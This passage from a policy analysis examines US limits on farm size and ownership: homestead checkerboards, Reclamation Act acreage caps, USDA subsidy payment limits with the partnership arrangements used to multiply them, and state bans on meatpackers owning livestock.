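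The best evidence on cause and effect comes from nineteenth-century land grants. Under the 1862 Homestead Act, settlers could claim up to 160 acres if they farmed the land for five years. Along new railroads, the government kept the even-numbered square miles mostly for homesteaders and gave the odd-numbered ones to railroad companies, which sold them with no acreage limit. This created a checkerboard of small and large owners on nearly identical land.

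Smith (2026) finds in *Land Concentration and Long-Run Development in the Frontier United States* that, about 150 years later, the odd-numbered squares are worth 4.5 percent less and have 23 percent less fixed capital, such as buildings. Large owners often rented out land for a share of the crop, so tenants who improved it kept only part of the gain. In counties where tenants usually paid cash rent instead, Smith found little or no loss. This suggests that the rental contract was a cause, as well as the size of the holding.

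Neighboring squares share the same town, so this comparison can't show whether large owners harmed towns. Another of Smith's tests found that homestead squares inside the checkerboard are worth less than land just outside it, although both were open to homesteaders, which suggests that large owners also affected their neighbors. However, *There's No Such Thing As Free Land* (Mattheis and Raz, 2021) found that areas with more homesteading are poorer and more rural today, so small owners alone evidently didn't guarantee a prosperous community.

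### How to measure the laws' effect

A convincing study would follow the same counties before and after a law changed. Researchers could use the 1970 and 1980 censuses to study the laws that six states passed in the 1970s, and later data to study the court rulings against South Dakota's and Nebraska's amendments. For Nebraska, they could compare the western counties with neighboring counties in Colorado and Wyoming, which had no such laws. Corn prices rose steeply soon after the Nebraska rulings, but counties on both sides of the border have much the same weather and markets, so the price rise should have affected them similarly.

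Because so few states changed their laws, researchers would also need to check how often a gap of the same size appears by chance. They could pretend that each unaffected state lost its law in the same year and count how many showed as large a change. If only two or three states limited who may own data centers, economists would have the same trouble measuring the local effects.

Kansas, where counties voted on corporate hog and dairy farms, may offer the best test. Counties that narrowly approved the farms should resemble those that narrowly rejected them, and they all share a state government. Researchers would first have to check that corporate farms moved into the counties that allowed them. If the farms didn't, any difference in poverty or unemployment must have another cause.

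## What happened when federal law capped acres and subsidies?

State corporate-farming laws restricted who could own a farm but mostly did not limit its size. Congress has instead tried two size caps, one on the acres a farmer can irrigate with cheap water from federal projects and one on the crop subsidies a person can collect in a year. Both apply to public support, so a farmer who exceeds a cap loses some of that support but can usually keep the farm.

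Much of the evidence comes from GAO, the audit agency of Congress (called the General Accounting Office until 2004 and the Government Accountability Office since). Its auditors used farm records to identify the people behind each partnership and trust. They mostly picked large operations, so their cases are better evidence of how farmers got around the caps than of how often they did.

### The 160-acre limit

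In the dry western states, the Interior Department's Bureau of Reclamation builds dams and canals and sells the water to irrigation districts, which deliver it to farmers. Farmers pay much less than the water costs to supply because they repay the government's construction spending without interest, and income from hydroelectric power covers the part that officials decide they can't afford. In California's Central Valley Project, the subsidy averaged about $14 an acre each year, according to GAO's 1972 report *Congress Should Reevaluate The 160-Acre Limitation On Land Eligible To Receive Water*.

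The Reclamation Act of 1902 let each landowner buy subsidized water from federal projects for no more than 160 acres, and only if the owner lived on the land or nearby. Congress wanted to break up large estates, spread the subsidy among many settlers and encourage family farms. But the act didn't make anyone sell land. In 1926 Congress required owners to sign a contract to sell their excess acres before those acres could get water. The sale price couldn't include any value added by the water project. Owners had ten years to sell and could use project water on the excess land in the meantime.

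Interior Department rulings soon loosened the cap. In 1904 the secretary let owners transfer excess land to a wife or children, and a later ruling let a married couple irrigate 320 acres. The Bureau also applied the cap separately in each irrigation district. GAO found a corporation that irrigated about 1,500 acres across 11 districts, with no more than 160 in each. Three brothers and their wives irrigated about 2,000 acres across three districts. The Bureau gradually stopped enforcing the residency rule.

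Some owners who had promised to sell their excess land sold it to people close to them. One company transferred 354 acres to its president and the president's father, mother and sister. Another missed its ten-year deadline to sell 1,906 excess acres. The Bureau gave it more time, and the company moved the land into 26 new corporations and gave their shares to its stockholders. No stockholder had an interest in more than 160 acres, so all the land qualified for water.

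Leasing was an even simpler way around the cap, which counted only the acres a person owned. A farmer could rent any number of 160-acre tracts from other people. In seven Central Valley districts that GAO examined, the ten largest operators in each, 70 in all, worked 230,525 of the 502,499 acres that received project water in 1971, or 46 percent.

The results fell especially far short of what Congress had been promised in the Westlands Water District, on the west side of California's San Joaquin Valley. A congressman speaking for the district's landowners had said the project would create 6,000 new farms. According to LeVeen's *A Political Economic Analysis of the 1982 Reclamation Act* (1983), there were at most 100 new farms 15 years after the first water arrived. LeVeen argued that the 160-acre limit had helped large landowners politically, because it let them present the subsidy as support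 for small farms.

The Bureau did enforce the limit against some owners, including DiGiorgio, a California farm company that became a conglomerate during the 1960s. Robert DiGiorgio listed the limit among the reasons for moving away from farming, along with the weather and uncertain markets, according to the Texas Observer (1969). The case suggests that a strictly enforced cap could help push a large company out of farming.

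### The 960-acre limit

In the 1970s critics went to court to make the Interior Department enforce the old law, and the department proposed strict new rules. Landowners asked Congress for a different law. The Reclamation Reform Act of 1982 dropped the residency requirement and raised the cap to 960 acres for a family or a corporation with few shareholders, and to 640 acres for a corporation with more than 25. Congress meant the caps to count leased land as well as owned land. It also let a farm get project water for more than 960 acres if it paid the "full cost" for the extra land, including interest on the government's construction spending.

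LeVeen expected the higher price to break up the biggest farms. About 1,230 of the 47,638 farms on project land were larger than 960 acres, but they covered 31 percent of it. In Westlands, farms that large covered 85 percent of the land. LeVeen estimated that a Westlands farmer could afford about $35 for an acre-foot of water, enough to cover an acre one foot deep. The subsidized price was around $25 and the full cost about $60.

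A farm slightly above the cap could still survive by averaging the two prices. If it had x acres above 960, it would pay

average price = (960 × $25 + x × $60) / (960 + x)

The average reaches $35 for a farm of about 1,340 acres. Much of Westlands belonged to operations averaging 6,000 acres, which would have paid about $54. LeVeen predicted they would have to split up or shrink. Another economist, Charles Moore, thought Westlands landowners would simply pay the higher price.

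LeVeen also noted that the law didn't clearly define a farm, so a 5,000-acre operation might call itself five farms and carry on as before.

### Farms divided on paper

Several large farms did just that. GAO's *Water Subsidies* (1989) found that Congress had intended to limit each farm to 960 acres but had written the cap for each "landholding". The act didn't address whether someone could run several landholdings as one farm and get subsidized water for all of them. Duffus (1991), in *Water Subsidies*, testimony for GAO before a Senate subcommittee, described five cases. All the names except Westhaven are GAO's inventions:

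| Operation | Acres | How the owners divided it |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Farms | 12,345 | 15 landholdings, using 18 partnerships, 24 corporations and 11 trusts |
| Gamma Farms | 4,638 | Four landholdings within one family |
| Delta Farms | 1,569 | Four landholdings, using seven partnership agreements |
| Epsilon Farms | 3,116 | One trust for 10 family members |
| Westhaven Trust | 23,238 | One trust for 326 employees |

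The Westhaven Trust bought its land from the J.G. Boswell Company, one of California's largest growers. The beneficiaries were Boswell's salaried employees. Their shares averaged 71 acres, but none of them owned a particular field. The trust bought the ranch with one loan, and one trustee made the decisions for all of it. The act exempted land in a trust as long as no beneficiary's share exceeded the cap. Federal officials said the arrangement brought Boswell more than $1 million a year in subsidies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May Tighten Rules on Subsidized Water to Farms*.

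Dividing a farm was profitable. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Water Leaks* put the subsidized price of water at $17 an acre-foot and the higher price at $42. Central Valley crops needed about three acre-feet per acre, so the subsidy was worth about $75 an acre. Each extra landholding of 960 acres could therefore save a farm about $72,000 a year, enough to cover a lot of legal work.

GAO's auditors could tell the pieces were still one farm because the owners had changed little besides the paperwork. At Alpha Farms, one partnership leased all 12,345 acres and sublet them to the others. A single loan financed the operation, and two management companies ran all 15 landholdings. At Gamma Farms, the manager admitted that the family was running the four landholdings as one. Duffus listed 11 such signs, including shared equipment, shared managers and partners who promised to cover one another's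 debts.

In 1989, GAO recommended that Congress apply the cap to any group of landholdings "farmed or operated as a unit". Under the proposal, officials could presume that landholdings were one farm if their ownership, management or financing suggested it, and the farmer could offer evidence to the contrary. This rule would have attributed land to whoever controlled it, whereas the 1982 act mostly went by whose name was on it. Congress had not adopted the proposal more than five years later. A limit on how many AI chips one company may hold would need a similar rule based on control, because companies can rent chips much as farmers rent land.

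Writing such a rule is hard, as the bills that Congress considered in 1991 show. Duffus checked four of them against the five farms:

- A House bill left out shared loans as evidence that several landholdings were one farm. It also cleared relatives who dealt with one another on ordinary commercial terms. Three of the five farms might have kept their extra subsidized water.
- A Senate bill let up to 25 "active farmers" combine their landholdings, which would have allowed 24,000 subsidized acres in one operation. To be active, a farmer had to spend 500 hours a year on work that helped the farm. Four of the five farms might have qualified.
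- The Bureau's own draft applied the cap to whoever made most of the decisions. At Alpha Farms, four people shared the decisions for nine of the landholdings, so officials would have struggled to pick one. Three farms could have continued.
- A draft by Senator Bradley, the subcommittee's chairman, might have stopped all five. But its main provisions would not have applied in at least 11 of the 17 western states with Bureau water.

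Duffus expected some farmers to reorganize again whatever Congress passed. The Westhaven Trust, for example, could split into smaller trusts that each hired the same Boswell subsidiary to farm the land. In 1998 the Bureau of Reclamation's *Information Requirements for Certain Farm Operations In Excess of 960 Acres* proposed making some operators with more than 960 acres report what services they provided and on which land.

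### Did the water cap make farms smaller?

*Water Leaks* reports that some owners of large farms sold land, some paid the higher price for water and some divided their farms on paper, but it is much less clear how many did each. The other Los Angeles Times article reported that consultants had counted 1,400 western farms larger than 960 acres and found only 120 that got subsidized water on land above the limit. An official said the rest were paying the higher rates. If so, the cap made water more expensive for more than 90 percent of these farms but didn't keep them under 960 acres. Hal Candee of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, found the figure hard to believe. The figure also depends on how the consultants counted, because Alpha Farms wouldn't have been among the 1,400 if they counted it as 15 separate farms.

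Figures on who gets the water don't settle the question either. According to *California Water Subsidies*, by the environmental campaign group EWG, the top 10 percent of Central Valley Project farms received 67 percent of its irrigation water in 2002. Those 683 farms averaged 2,300 acre-feet each, enough for about 770 acres at three acre-feet an acre. A typical farm in the group could therefore have been within the 960-acre cap, which permits a good deal of inequality among farms.

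Even if the government had enforced the old 160-acre limit, farm families might still have earned high incomes. Seckler and Young (1978), in *Economic and Policy Implications of the 160-Acre Limitation in Federal Reclamation Law*, studied proposals for strict enforcement in two large California districts and concluded that the proposed rules would still have allowed overly generous family incomes there.

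Economists do not seem to have measured the cap's effect on farm size directly. Congress exempted landowners in the Imperial Valley and in some San Joaquin Valley districts with water from Army Corps of Engineers dams. A study could compare farm sizes there with those in similar California districts that had to comply, before and after 1982. Without such a study, we can say only that the cap raised costs for some large farms and that several of the largest avoided it.

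### How partnerships multiply a subsidy limit

USDA pays growers of major crops such as corn, cotton and rice when prices or revenues fall below set levels. Under the 2014 farm bill, the main programs paid one person at most $125,000 a year, plus another $125,000 for peanuts.

The limit a farm faced depended on its legal form. A corporation had one limit, however many shareholders it had. A general partnership had one limit for each member who qualified. Its subsidy was therefore the smaller of two amounts:

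subsidy = the smaller of (A × r) and (n × L)

GAO's *Farm Programs* (2020) gives the example of a 12,500-acre farm that could earn $80 an acre, or $1 million in all. Because payments are limited to $125,000 per qualifying member, the farm would get $125,000 with one member and the full $1 million with eight.

At that rate, each member's limit covers about 1,560 acres. A partnership already at its limit can take on that much more land and collect the subsidy on all of it by adding one member. The limit does little to discourage growth if the farm can find enough people who qualify.

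### Who counts as a farmer

After news reports that people who didn't farm were collecting subsidies, Congress passed the Farm Program Payments Integrity Act in 1987. The act required recipients to be "actively engaged in farming". To qualify, a person must contribute land, capital or equipment, as well as labor or "active personal management". The person's share of profits and losses must match the contribution, and the contribution must be at risk.

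The new law saved very little at first, reducing payments by only $3.4 million in 1989, according to GAO's *Agriculture Payments*. Farmers had time to reorganize before the rules took effect, and 12 of the 52 operations in a USDA review did so to avoid losing payments.

One weakness was the three-entity rule, which let a person collect as an individual and through two companies. GAO's *Farm Program Payments* (2004) shows how this worked when the limit was $180,000. A partnership could consist of Individual A, a corporation that A and B owned equally, and another that A and C owned equally. The partnership could collect $540,000, and A would get $360,000 of it, double the limit.

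The 2008 farm bill replaced the three-entity rule with direct attribution. USDA now traces payments through companies to their owners and counts each person's share toward that person's limit. Payments to a child under 18 generally count toward the parents' limits. These rules stop one person from collecting the maximum several times, but a farm can still collect more by adding people.

The easiest way to qualify those people was to call them managers. To qualify through labor, a person had to work 1,000 hours a year or half the hours that their share of the farm would need, whichever was less. In 1988, USDA proposed the same threshold for management. Some commenters replied that the quality of a decision matters more than the time it takes, and others said 1,000 hours was too many. USDA dropped the hours and required only that the management be critical to the farm's profits. In the 2001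 reviews that GAO surveyed, 99 percent of 992 recipients claimed to contribute management, alone or combined with labor.

In 2001, one general partnership had 11 partners and 11,900 acres. All 11 lived outside the state where the farm was, and all claimed an equal share of the management. They held five meetings that year, two of them at the farm. Some partners joined by telephone, and only one attended every meeting in person. USDA accepted all 11, and the partnership collected about $1 million. State officials later agreed with GAO that the evidence for some partners was questionable, but had no plans to reopen the case.

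### How much the extra partners were worth

In 2001 general partnerships were 26 percent of the entities that received farm payments, but they collected 45 percent of the money that went to entities. The largest partnerships collected the most:

| Partners | Number of partnerships | Average payment | Average per partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19,152 | $57,890 | $28,945 |
| 3–5 | 15,459 | $75,626 | $15,000–$25,000 |
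| 6–10 | 2,296 | $146,118 | $15,000–$24,000 |
| 11–20 | 252 | $186,410 | $9,000–$17,000 |
| 21 or more | 34 | $698,235 | $33,000 or less |

The last column shows GAO's averages divided by the number of partners. All the figures are far below the 2001 limits, which totaled $230,000 a person. Most partnerships therefore did not need extra partners to collect their full subsidy, and many of the partners were probably relatives who really farmed together. The 34 largest partnerships received less than 1 percent of the money that went to general partnerships. The limits mattered mainly to a small number of very large farms, which were also the most able to add members.

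In 2015, a partnership growing rice, soybeans and corn in the Midwest and South collected $3,708,108 in subsidies, the most of any farm that year, according to GAO's *Farm Programs* (2018). Its 34 members were 32 corporations and two individuals. Twenty-five people claimed to contribute management, and nobody claimed to contribute labor. Ten spouses also qualified, because USDA can credit both members of a couple when one of them manages the farm.

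The partnership could receive at most 34 × $125,000, or $4.25 million, and it collected 87 percent of that. It needed about 30 members to collect that much. As a single corporation, the same farm could have received at most $125,000.

### What happened when USDA limited managers

In 2013 GAO suggested that Congress tighten the definition of management. It had found a partnership that collected about $651,000 in 2012 and had 22 members, 16 of whom claimed to be managers. The 2014 farm bill required USDA to write new rules but exempted partnerships whose members were all relatives. USDA allowed other partnerships no more than three managers, each of whom had to put in at least 500 hours a year or a quarter of the farm's management time.

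Under the new rule, the partnership with 34 members would have had three managers and three spouses, and a ceiling of $750,000. Its members avoided this by splitting into three partnerships. GAO describes them:

| New partnership | People who qualified | How they qualified | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 8 | Management, with no limit on family managers | $1,000,000 |
| First nonfamily | 10 | Labor | $1,250,000 |
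| Second nonfamily | 9 | Labor | $1,125,000 |

Together they could collect up to $3,375,000. They received $2.8 million in 2016 and $1.7 million in 2017, when payments to farmers were falling generally. They received $4.8 million in 2018, when USDA also compensated farmers for losses from trade disputes.

If all the new labor claims were true, the rule had some effect, since people who had only managed now worked a substantial number of hours in the fields. But nobody in the old partnership had claimed any labor in 2015, and GAO doesn't say whether the work itself changed.

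Another partnership had 12 members and 10 managers plus two spouses in 2015. In 2016 the same people claimed a combination of management and labor, and the partnership's payments rose from nearly $1.1 million to nearly $1.4 million, according to Investigate Midwest's *USDA payments to non-farmers remain high* (2018). Relabeling their work this way would not have been enough once the rule applied in full, because the limit of three also covers people who combine management and labor. In 2017 a partnership with the same mix of members, probably the same one, claimed only labor. A third partnership dropped its one nonfamily member and became exempt.

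The rule seems to have saved little money on the largest farms. Average payments to the 20 partnerships and joint ventures that received the most in 2015 fell by 59 percent by 2017, but all payments subject to the active-farming test fell by 63 percent, from $8.4 billion to $3.1 billion. Payments to farms picked for having an exceptionally high year would also tend to fall afterward, even without a new rule. Seventeen of the 20 highest-paid partnerships in 2017 were family operations with no limit on managers.

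Congress then widened the exemption in the 2018 farm bill by counting nieces, nephews and first cousins as family. In 2020 USDA extended the minimum management hours to family farms. But critics still say the management test is too easy to pass and encourages farms to add members just to collect more subsidies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA’s Actively Engaged in Farming (AEF) Requirement*.

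### Checking the claims

USDA's Farm Service Agency (FSA) reviews some farms each year to check whether members did what they claimed. For 2015 it assigned 256 reviews, after waivers, while about 27,000 general partnerships and joint ventures were receiving payments, a ratio of fewer than 1 in 100. The agency does concentrate its reviews on farms with high payments or recent reorganizations.

Reviewers accepted 98 percent of management claims in the 2010 reviews and 97 percent in those for 2015. GAO's *Farm Programs* (2013) found that the vague definition of management made the claims hard to check, so the high acceptance rates may not mean that most people were honest. Large farms also hire consultants to prepare their paperwork, which one state official said was always good enough to support the claim.

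Interviews could catch people whom reviewers missed when they checked documents. In 2018 reviewers interviewed a farm family's adult child, who lived hundreds of miles away, and concluded that this person wasn't managing anything. But GAO found interviews in only six of the 27 review files it examined. Officials in one state had skipped interviews with six members whose evidence they considered weak, because they expected the farm to win on appeal.

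The agency got faster at completing reviews. State offices finished 14 percent of the 2010 reviews within a year and 60 percent of the 2016 reviews within 13 months. But its records still had errors, and headquarters did not learn that three states had done none of their reviews for certain years until GAO asked for information.

### Collecting the money without owning the farm

Even a perfect count of owners would miss some of the arrangements that GAO found in 2004. One partnership with more than 30 corporate members farmed more than 50,000 acres. It collected over $5 million in subsidies in 2001 and still lost money. It bought its land, fuel, equipment and credit from companies linked to one person, and sold its crops to other companies linked to that person.

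The prices favored those companies. One of them lent the farm $6 million at 10 percent interest when similar loans cost 8 percent, which would add $120,000 a year. In one sale, the farm received only about $500,000 for grain worth about $1 million, after fees for drying, storage and quality. The person behind these companies had set up the farm's legal structure but owned no direct share of it, so an attribution rule that follows ownership would count none of the subsidy toward that person's limit.

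The 1987 act lets USDA deny payments to anyone who uses a "scheme or device" to evade the limits. Some officials believed they had to prove intent to defraud, although neither the act nor the regulations clearly required this. They worried about losing on appeal and seldom pursued such cases. GAO referred this farm and a similar family operation to USDA's inspector general.

### The 2025 changes

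In July 2025 Congress raised the limit to $155,000 a person and tied future increases to inflation in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The act also gave other "pass-through" businesses, whose owners pay the tax on the profits themselves, the same treatment as general partnerships. These businesses include most limited liability companies (LLCs).

An LLC with five active members previously had one subsidy limit of $125,000. It now has five limits of $155,000, or $775,000 in total. Some large farms had avoided the personal liability of a general partnership by making corporations or LLCs the partners. Now an ordinary LLC can have both the extra limits and protection from liability.

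The change may matter to relatively few farms. LLCs received an average of $21,096 each in 2018, so most had no use for a second limit. The gains will go to large farms that were already at the cap.

### Do subsidies make farms grow?

Large farms' share of US production rose from 23 to 41 percent between 1991 and 2015, and subsidies also shifted toward them (McFadden and Hoppe 2017, *The Evolving Distribution of Payments From Commodity, Conservation, and Federal Crop Insurance*). The subsidy programs pay mostly by the acre or bushel, so larger farms would collect more even if the money had no effect on their growth.

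Roberts and Key (2008), in *Agricultural Payments and Land Concentration*, used farm census records to compare ZIP codes. Cropland became concentrated on large farms faster in ZIP codes that had been receiving higher payments per acre, even after they controlled for location and for how concentrated the land already was. Controlling for location helps because neighboring places have similar soil, weather and crops.

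The pattern is consistent with subsidies helping large farms buy out small ones, but places with high payments may differ in other ways. For example, growers of heavily subsidized crops may have had more to gain from large machinery. The study also doesn't measure the effect of a payment limit. A limit would have to reduce payments to the farms that are growing, and the partnerships show how easily those farms could raise their limits.

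### A size cap that did bind

The Philippines' 1988 land reform capped the land an owner could keep at five hectares, about 12 acres. The government redistributed land above the cap to landless people and small farmers, and severely restricted the recipients' right to sell or transfer it.

Adamopoulos and Restuccia (2020), in *Land Reform and Productivity*, estimated that the Philippine land reform cut average farm size by 34 percent and agricultural productivity by 17 percent. They used a model of the farm economy, fitted to data from Philippine farms before the reform, in which people differ in farming skill and choose whether to farm and which technology to use.

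Productivity falls in the model partly because the most skilled farmers can no longer work as much land. The reform also changes who farms and makes technology suited to larger farms less worthwhile. When the model lets a market allocate the land above the ceiling, the effects on farm size and productivity are about a third as large. Most of the loss therefore comes from the government choosing who gets the land and banning its transfer.

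These effects are simulated and depend on how well the model describes Philippine farming. Productivity is also only one way to judge a land reform meant to give land to people who had none. But the contrast with the American caps is large. The Philippine government took land from owners who exceeded the ceiling and restricted later transfers, while an American farmer could often comply by setting up another trust or adding a partner.

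## How did meatpackers control farms without owning them?

A meatpacker can direct a farm without holding any land, so most corporate-farming laws and acreage caps don't apply to it. Under a production contract, the packer owns the pigs and decides what they eat and when they leave the farmer's barn. Such contracts covered 5 percent of US hog production in 1992 and 69 percent in 2015, according to *U.S. Hog Production* (Davis, Dimitri and colleagues, 2022).

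Packers had a strong reason to want influence over farms, because a large slaughterhouse is cheap to run only when it is busy. MacDonald (2024) reports in *Concentration in U.S. Meatpacking Industry and How It Affects Competition* that by 1997 nearly 90 percent of hogs went through plants that handled at least a million a year, up from 38 percent twenty years earlier. A plant of that size needs about 4,000 hogs every working day. Packers secured this supply by buying farms or, more often, by signing contracts with farmers.

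### Inside a production contract

A grower first builds a barn that meets the company's requirements, usually with borrowed money. The company then delivers young pigs and their feed. The grower feeds and checks the animals, keeps the barn at the right temperature and deals with the manure. When the pigs reach slaughter weight, the company collects them, pays the grower a fee and sends the next batch.

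The Pig Site's *Production Contracts May Help Small Hog Farms Grow in Size* and the agricultural economics magazine Choices describe much the same division of duties for hogs and chickens. A typical hog contract works like this:

| | The company | The grower |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Owns them and picks the breed | Looks after them |
| Feed, medicine and transport | Chooses and pays for them | Gives the animals the feed and medicine |
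| Barn and equipment | Sets requirements | Owns them and owes the loan |
| Labor, power and repairs | Gives instructions | Pays for them |
| Manure | Usually has no part in it | Spreads it on fields or disposes of it |
| Changes in hog and feed prices | Gains or loses | Gets the same fee |
| End of the contract | Can send its pigs elsewhere | Still owes the loan |

This example uses invented figures to compare the risks of contract growing and independent farming. Suppose a grower borrows $700,000 at 7 percent over 15 years to build a barn for 2,400 pigs, and a company pays $100,000 a year to use it. After loan payments of about $77,000, the grower has about $23,000 left to cover power, repairs, insurance and their own work. If the price of hogs falls by $20 a head, an independent farmer who sells 6,000 a year loses $120,000, while the grower's fee stays the same. But if the company doesn't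 renew the contract after ten years, the grower still owes about $315,000 on a building that has little use except for raising pigs.

The grower's most important decision is therefore whether to sign the contract. After that, the grower can decide whom to hire and how to run the rest of the farm, but not which pigs to raise, what to feed them or whom to sell them to. The rest of the farm can matter a lot, because crops can use the pigs' manure as fertilizer and bring in other income. Midwestern growers were more likely to have such crops. In 2015 the average hog farm in Iowa and Minnesota spread manure on 167 acres, compared with 55 in North Carolina.

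In 2017, 575 contractors hired 8,557 growers to raise hogs, or about 15 growers each, according to USDA's *Packers and Stockyards Division* (2024). Many contractors are large farm businesses that sell their hogs to packers, so the 69 percent figure overstates how much of the country's hog production packers direct themselves. In 2022, packers owned 46 percent of the hogs slaughtered at the plants that report prices to USDA. They bought another 53 percent under formulas that tie the price to a published figure, such as the wholesale value of a pork carcass, and negotiated the price of only about 1 percent.

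### Federal rules for packers

Congress and the Justice Department had dealt with powerful packers long before production contracts became common. Swift, Armour, Cudahy, Wilson and Morris, which critics called the Meat Trust, dominated the industry in the early 1900s. In 1920 they settled an antitrust case by accepting a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. They agreed to give up their interests in stockyards, where farmers brought animals for sale, and in the railroads that served them, and to stay out of retail meat and unrelated groceries. This structural separation concerned what happened to animals and meat after they left the farm, and it didn't limit how many animals the five companies could slaughter.

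The Packers and Stockyards Act followed in 1921. It forbids packers to use any "unfair, unjustly discriminatory, or deceptive practice" and requires them to pay farmers promptly. Packers that buy at least $500,000 of livestock a year must post a bond, and a farmer who sells for cash and isn't paid has a claim on the packer's meat and livestock. Congress later extended the act to companies that contract with growers to raise hogs, and added protections for those growers in 2008. But hog contractors don't have to register, post a bond or file annual reports with USDA, so the government knows less about them than about packers.

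In *Livestock and Poultry* (2024), Farm Action, which campaigns against corporate power in farming, credits the federal measures with ending the five companies' control. By 1963 the top four packers handled only 26 percent of cattle and 33 percent of hogs. The report also describes another possible cause, the thousands of smaller plants that opened near farms. Trucks and better roads made those plants practical, and might have broken up the old system without the law.

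Concentration returned while the act was still in force. The four largest beef packers bought 36 percent of steers and heifers in 1980 and 81 percent in 1995. A court ended the 1920 decree in 1981, but that probably mattered little, because newer companies the decree had never covered, such as Iowa Beef Processors, led much of the change.

Weak enforcement may have contributed. The American Farm Bureau Federation's *Packers and Stockyards Act* attributes the act's loss of force partly to the government moving the responsible office within USDA seven times since 1921. In 2022 the office had 108 employees to oversee 5,863 businesses. But even perfect enforcement wouldn't have stopped a packer from growing, since the act mainly regulates how packers treat the people they trade with.

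In December 2001 the Senate voted to bar packers from owning, feeding or controlling livestock more than 14 days before slaughter. Opponents in the House argued that USDA had not shown that packers' own livestock lowered prices, and that farmers would find it harder to get loans without packers' backing. The national ban did not become law, which left the question to the states.

### Iowa

In 1975 Iowa became the first state to pass a law specifically against packers feeding livestock, according to *The Three Little Pigs and the Big Bad Wolf* (Moss 2013). The law made it illegal for a beef or pork processor to own, control or operate a feedlot in the state. It exempted poultry, and later versions also exempted cooperatives of Iowa farmers.

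In 1999 Smithfield Foods, the country's largest pork producer, announced it was buying Murphy Farms, which raised hogs in Iowa. The state's attorney general sued. Smithfield reorganized its Iowa business, and a state court let it finance an Iowa hog producer. Legislators responded by amending the law in 2000 and 2002. The 2002 version barred processors from financing hog farms or anyone who contracted for the care of hogs. It also expanded the definition of a processor to include anyone who had been an executive at a large processing company within the previous two years, presumably to stop packers from working through former managers.

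Smithfield, Murphy Farms and an Iowa company that raised Murphy's hogs then challenged the law in federal court. In January 2003 a district judge ruled that it discriminated against out-of-state businesses, partly because it allowed Iowa cooperatives to do things it prohibited Smithfield from doing. Curtis Meier, president of the Iowa Pork Producers Association, said the law was meant "to allow packers to be packers and let farmers raise pigs," according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Judge overturns law on livestock ownership*.

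While the state was appealing the ruling, the legislature removed the exemption for cooperatives. In *Smithfield Foods, Inc. v. Miller* (2004), the Eighth Circuit set the ruling aside and sent the case back so that the district judge could consider the new version. It took no position on whether either version was constitutional.

The two sides settled in September 2005, six months before the trial was due to start. Smithfield could contract with Iowa farmers if it accepted several conditions:

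- It could not punish growers for joining an association, reporting wrongdoing or telling others what their contracts said.
- It could not force growers to accept arbitration or make certain investments in their barns.
- For two years, at least 25 percent of the hogs it slaughtered had to come from the open market.
- It had to wait five years before raising hogs for slaughter in its own buildings.
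- It had to pay a total of $2.24 million for environmental work, research grants and scholarships.

These terms restricted packer-owned barns more than contracts, which Smithfield needed most. Gordon Allen, who had represented the state, thought Iowa would probably have lost in court. He told Moss that Smithfield wanted to end the bad publicity and had agreed to things that "really didn't hurt them." Steve Moline, another lawyer for the state, thought growers had gained more, because the settlement kept Smithfield from treating Iowa growers as it treated growers elsewhere and made it easier for a grower to afford a lawsuit. Both men were judging their own office's work, but Allen's remark is stronger evidence because it plays down what the state had won.

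Cargill and Hormel signed similar agreements in 2006, Tyson in 2009, and Christensen Farms and AgFeed in 2011. Iowa has kept renewing them. *Attorney General Bird Signs Agreements with Pork Processors* (2025) announced extensions for thirteen processors until September 2031. The ban is still in force, with a fine of $25,000 a day for violations, but the state now uses it mainly to get packers to negotiate. How much the state can ask for depends on how confident packers are that they would win in court.

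### Nebraska

Initiative 300 barred nonfamily packers from raising livestock in Nebraska, but in 1999 Senator Bromm described a way around it to the state legislature. A packer could have a feedlot operator or a general partnership of several individuals own the cattle, and would still "certainly have control over them" through its arrangements with the owners. The bill under debate became the Competitive Livestock Markets Act, which separately banned packers from owning livestock and remained after the courts struck down Initiative 300.

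In January 2015 Nebraska state senator Ken Schilz introduced a bill to lift the ban for hogs. It failed that year, but in January 2016 senators advanced it by 32 votes to 12. Douglas (2016) reports in *Nebraska's Livestock Market Faces Death by Big Meat Lobbying* that Smithfield spent $46,222 on lobbying in the state in the first nine months of 2015, partly for this bill. In December 2015 the company gave $12,450 to 19 senators, 18 of whom voted for the bill. The donations averaged about $655 each and may have gone mostly to senators who already agreed with Smithfield.

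Governor Pete Ricketts signed the repeal in February 2016. Supporters said it would help Nebraska's hog industry, which had grown more slowly than other states', according to Pork Business' *Nebraska Lifts Only Ban on Packer-owned Hogs in US*. Opponents expected farmers without a packer contract to have more trouble selling their hogs. Some cattle ranchers feared that the part of the ban covering cattle would be repealed next.

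### After the bans

Hog farming grew in Iowa after the settlement. The Census of Agriculture counted about 15 million hogs there in 2002 and about 23 million in 2017. Contracts covered 59 percent of the hogs sold in Iowa and Minnesota in 2017, compared with 91 percent in North Carolina. The Iowa ban may have helped more farmers stay independent, but Midwestern hog farmers also had more cropland and could grow feed for their own pigs.

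The open market for hogs was already tiny when Nebraska repealed its ban. One senator who opposed the repeal called Nebraska the last state with a cash market for hogs. Nationally, negotiated sales fell from just over 3 percent of packers' purchases in 2013 to less than 3 percent in 2014 and about 1 percent by 2021. The ban had not preserved the national market, although it may have helped farmers in the state.

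These totals don't isolate the effect of either state's change. A study would have to compare Nebraska with similar states before and after 2016, and other events could distort that comparison if they affected Nebraska differently from its neighbors. A virus killed more than 8 million US pigs in 2013 and 2014, so herds were recovering around the time of the repeal. Disease in China's herds then increased demand for American pork in 2018 and 2019, and the pandemic disrupted slaughterhouses in 2020. Matthey and Royer's study of Nebraska hog herds can't show the repeal's effect because its data end in 1996.

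Iowa would be harder to study because its policy has no clear end date. Smithfield was already doing business there before it settled, and the other packers chose when to sign. If a company grew after signing, it may have signed because it already planned to grow.

### Why packing stayed concentrated

The latest official shares, for 2021, are 81 percent of steers and heifers and 65 percent of hogs for the four largest packers of each:

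| Year | Steers and heifers | Hogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 36% | 34% |
| 2012 | 85% | 64% |
| 2019 | 85% | 67% |
| 2021 | 81% | 65% |

USDA attributes the fall in beef after 2019 mainly to disruptions at the big plants during the pandemic.

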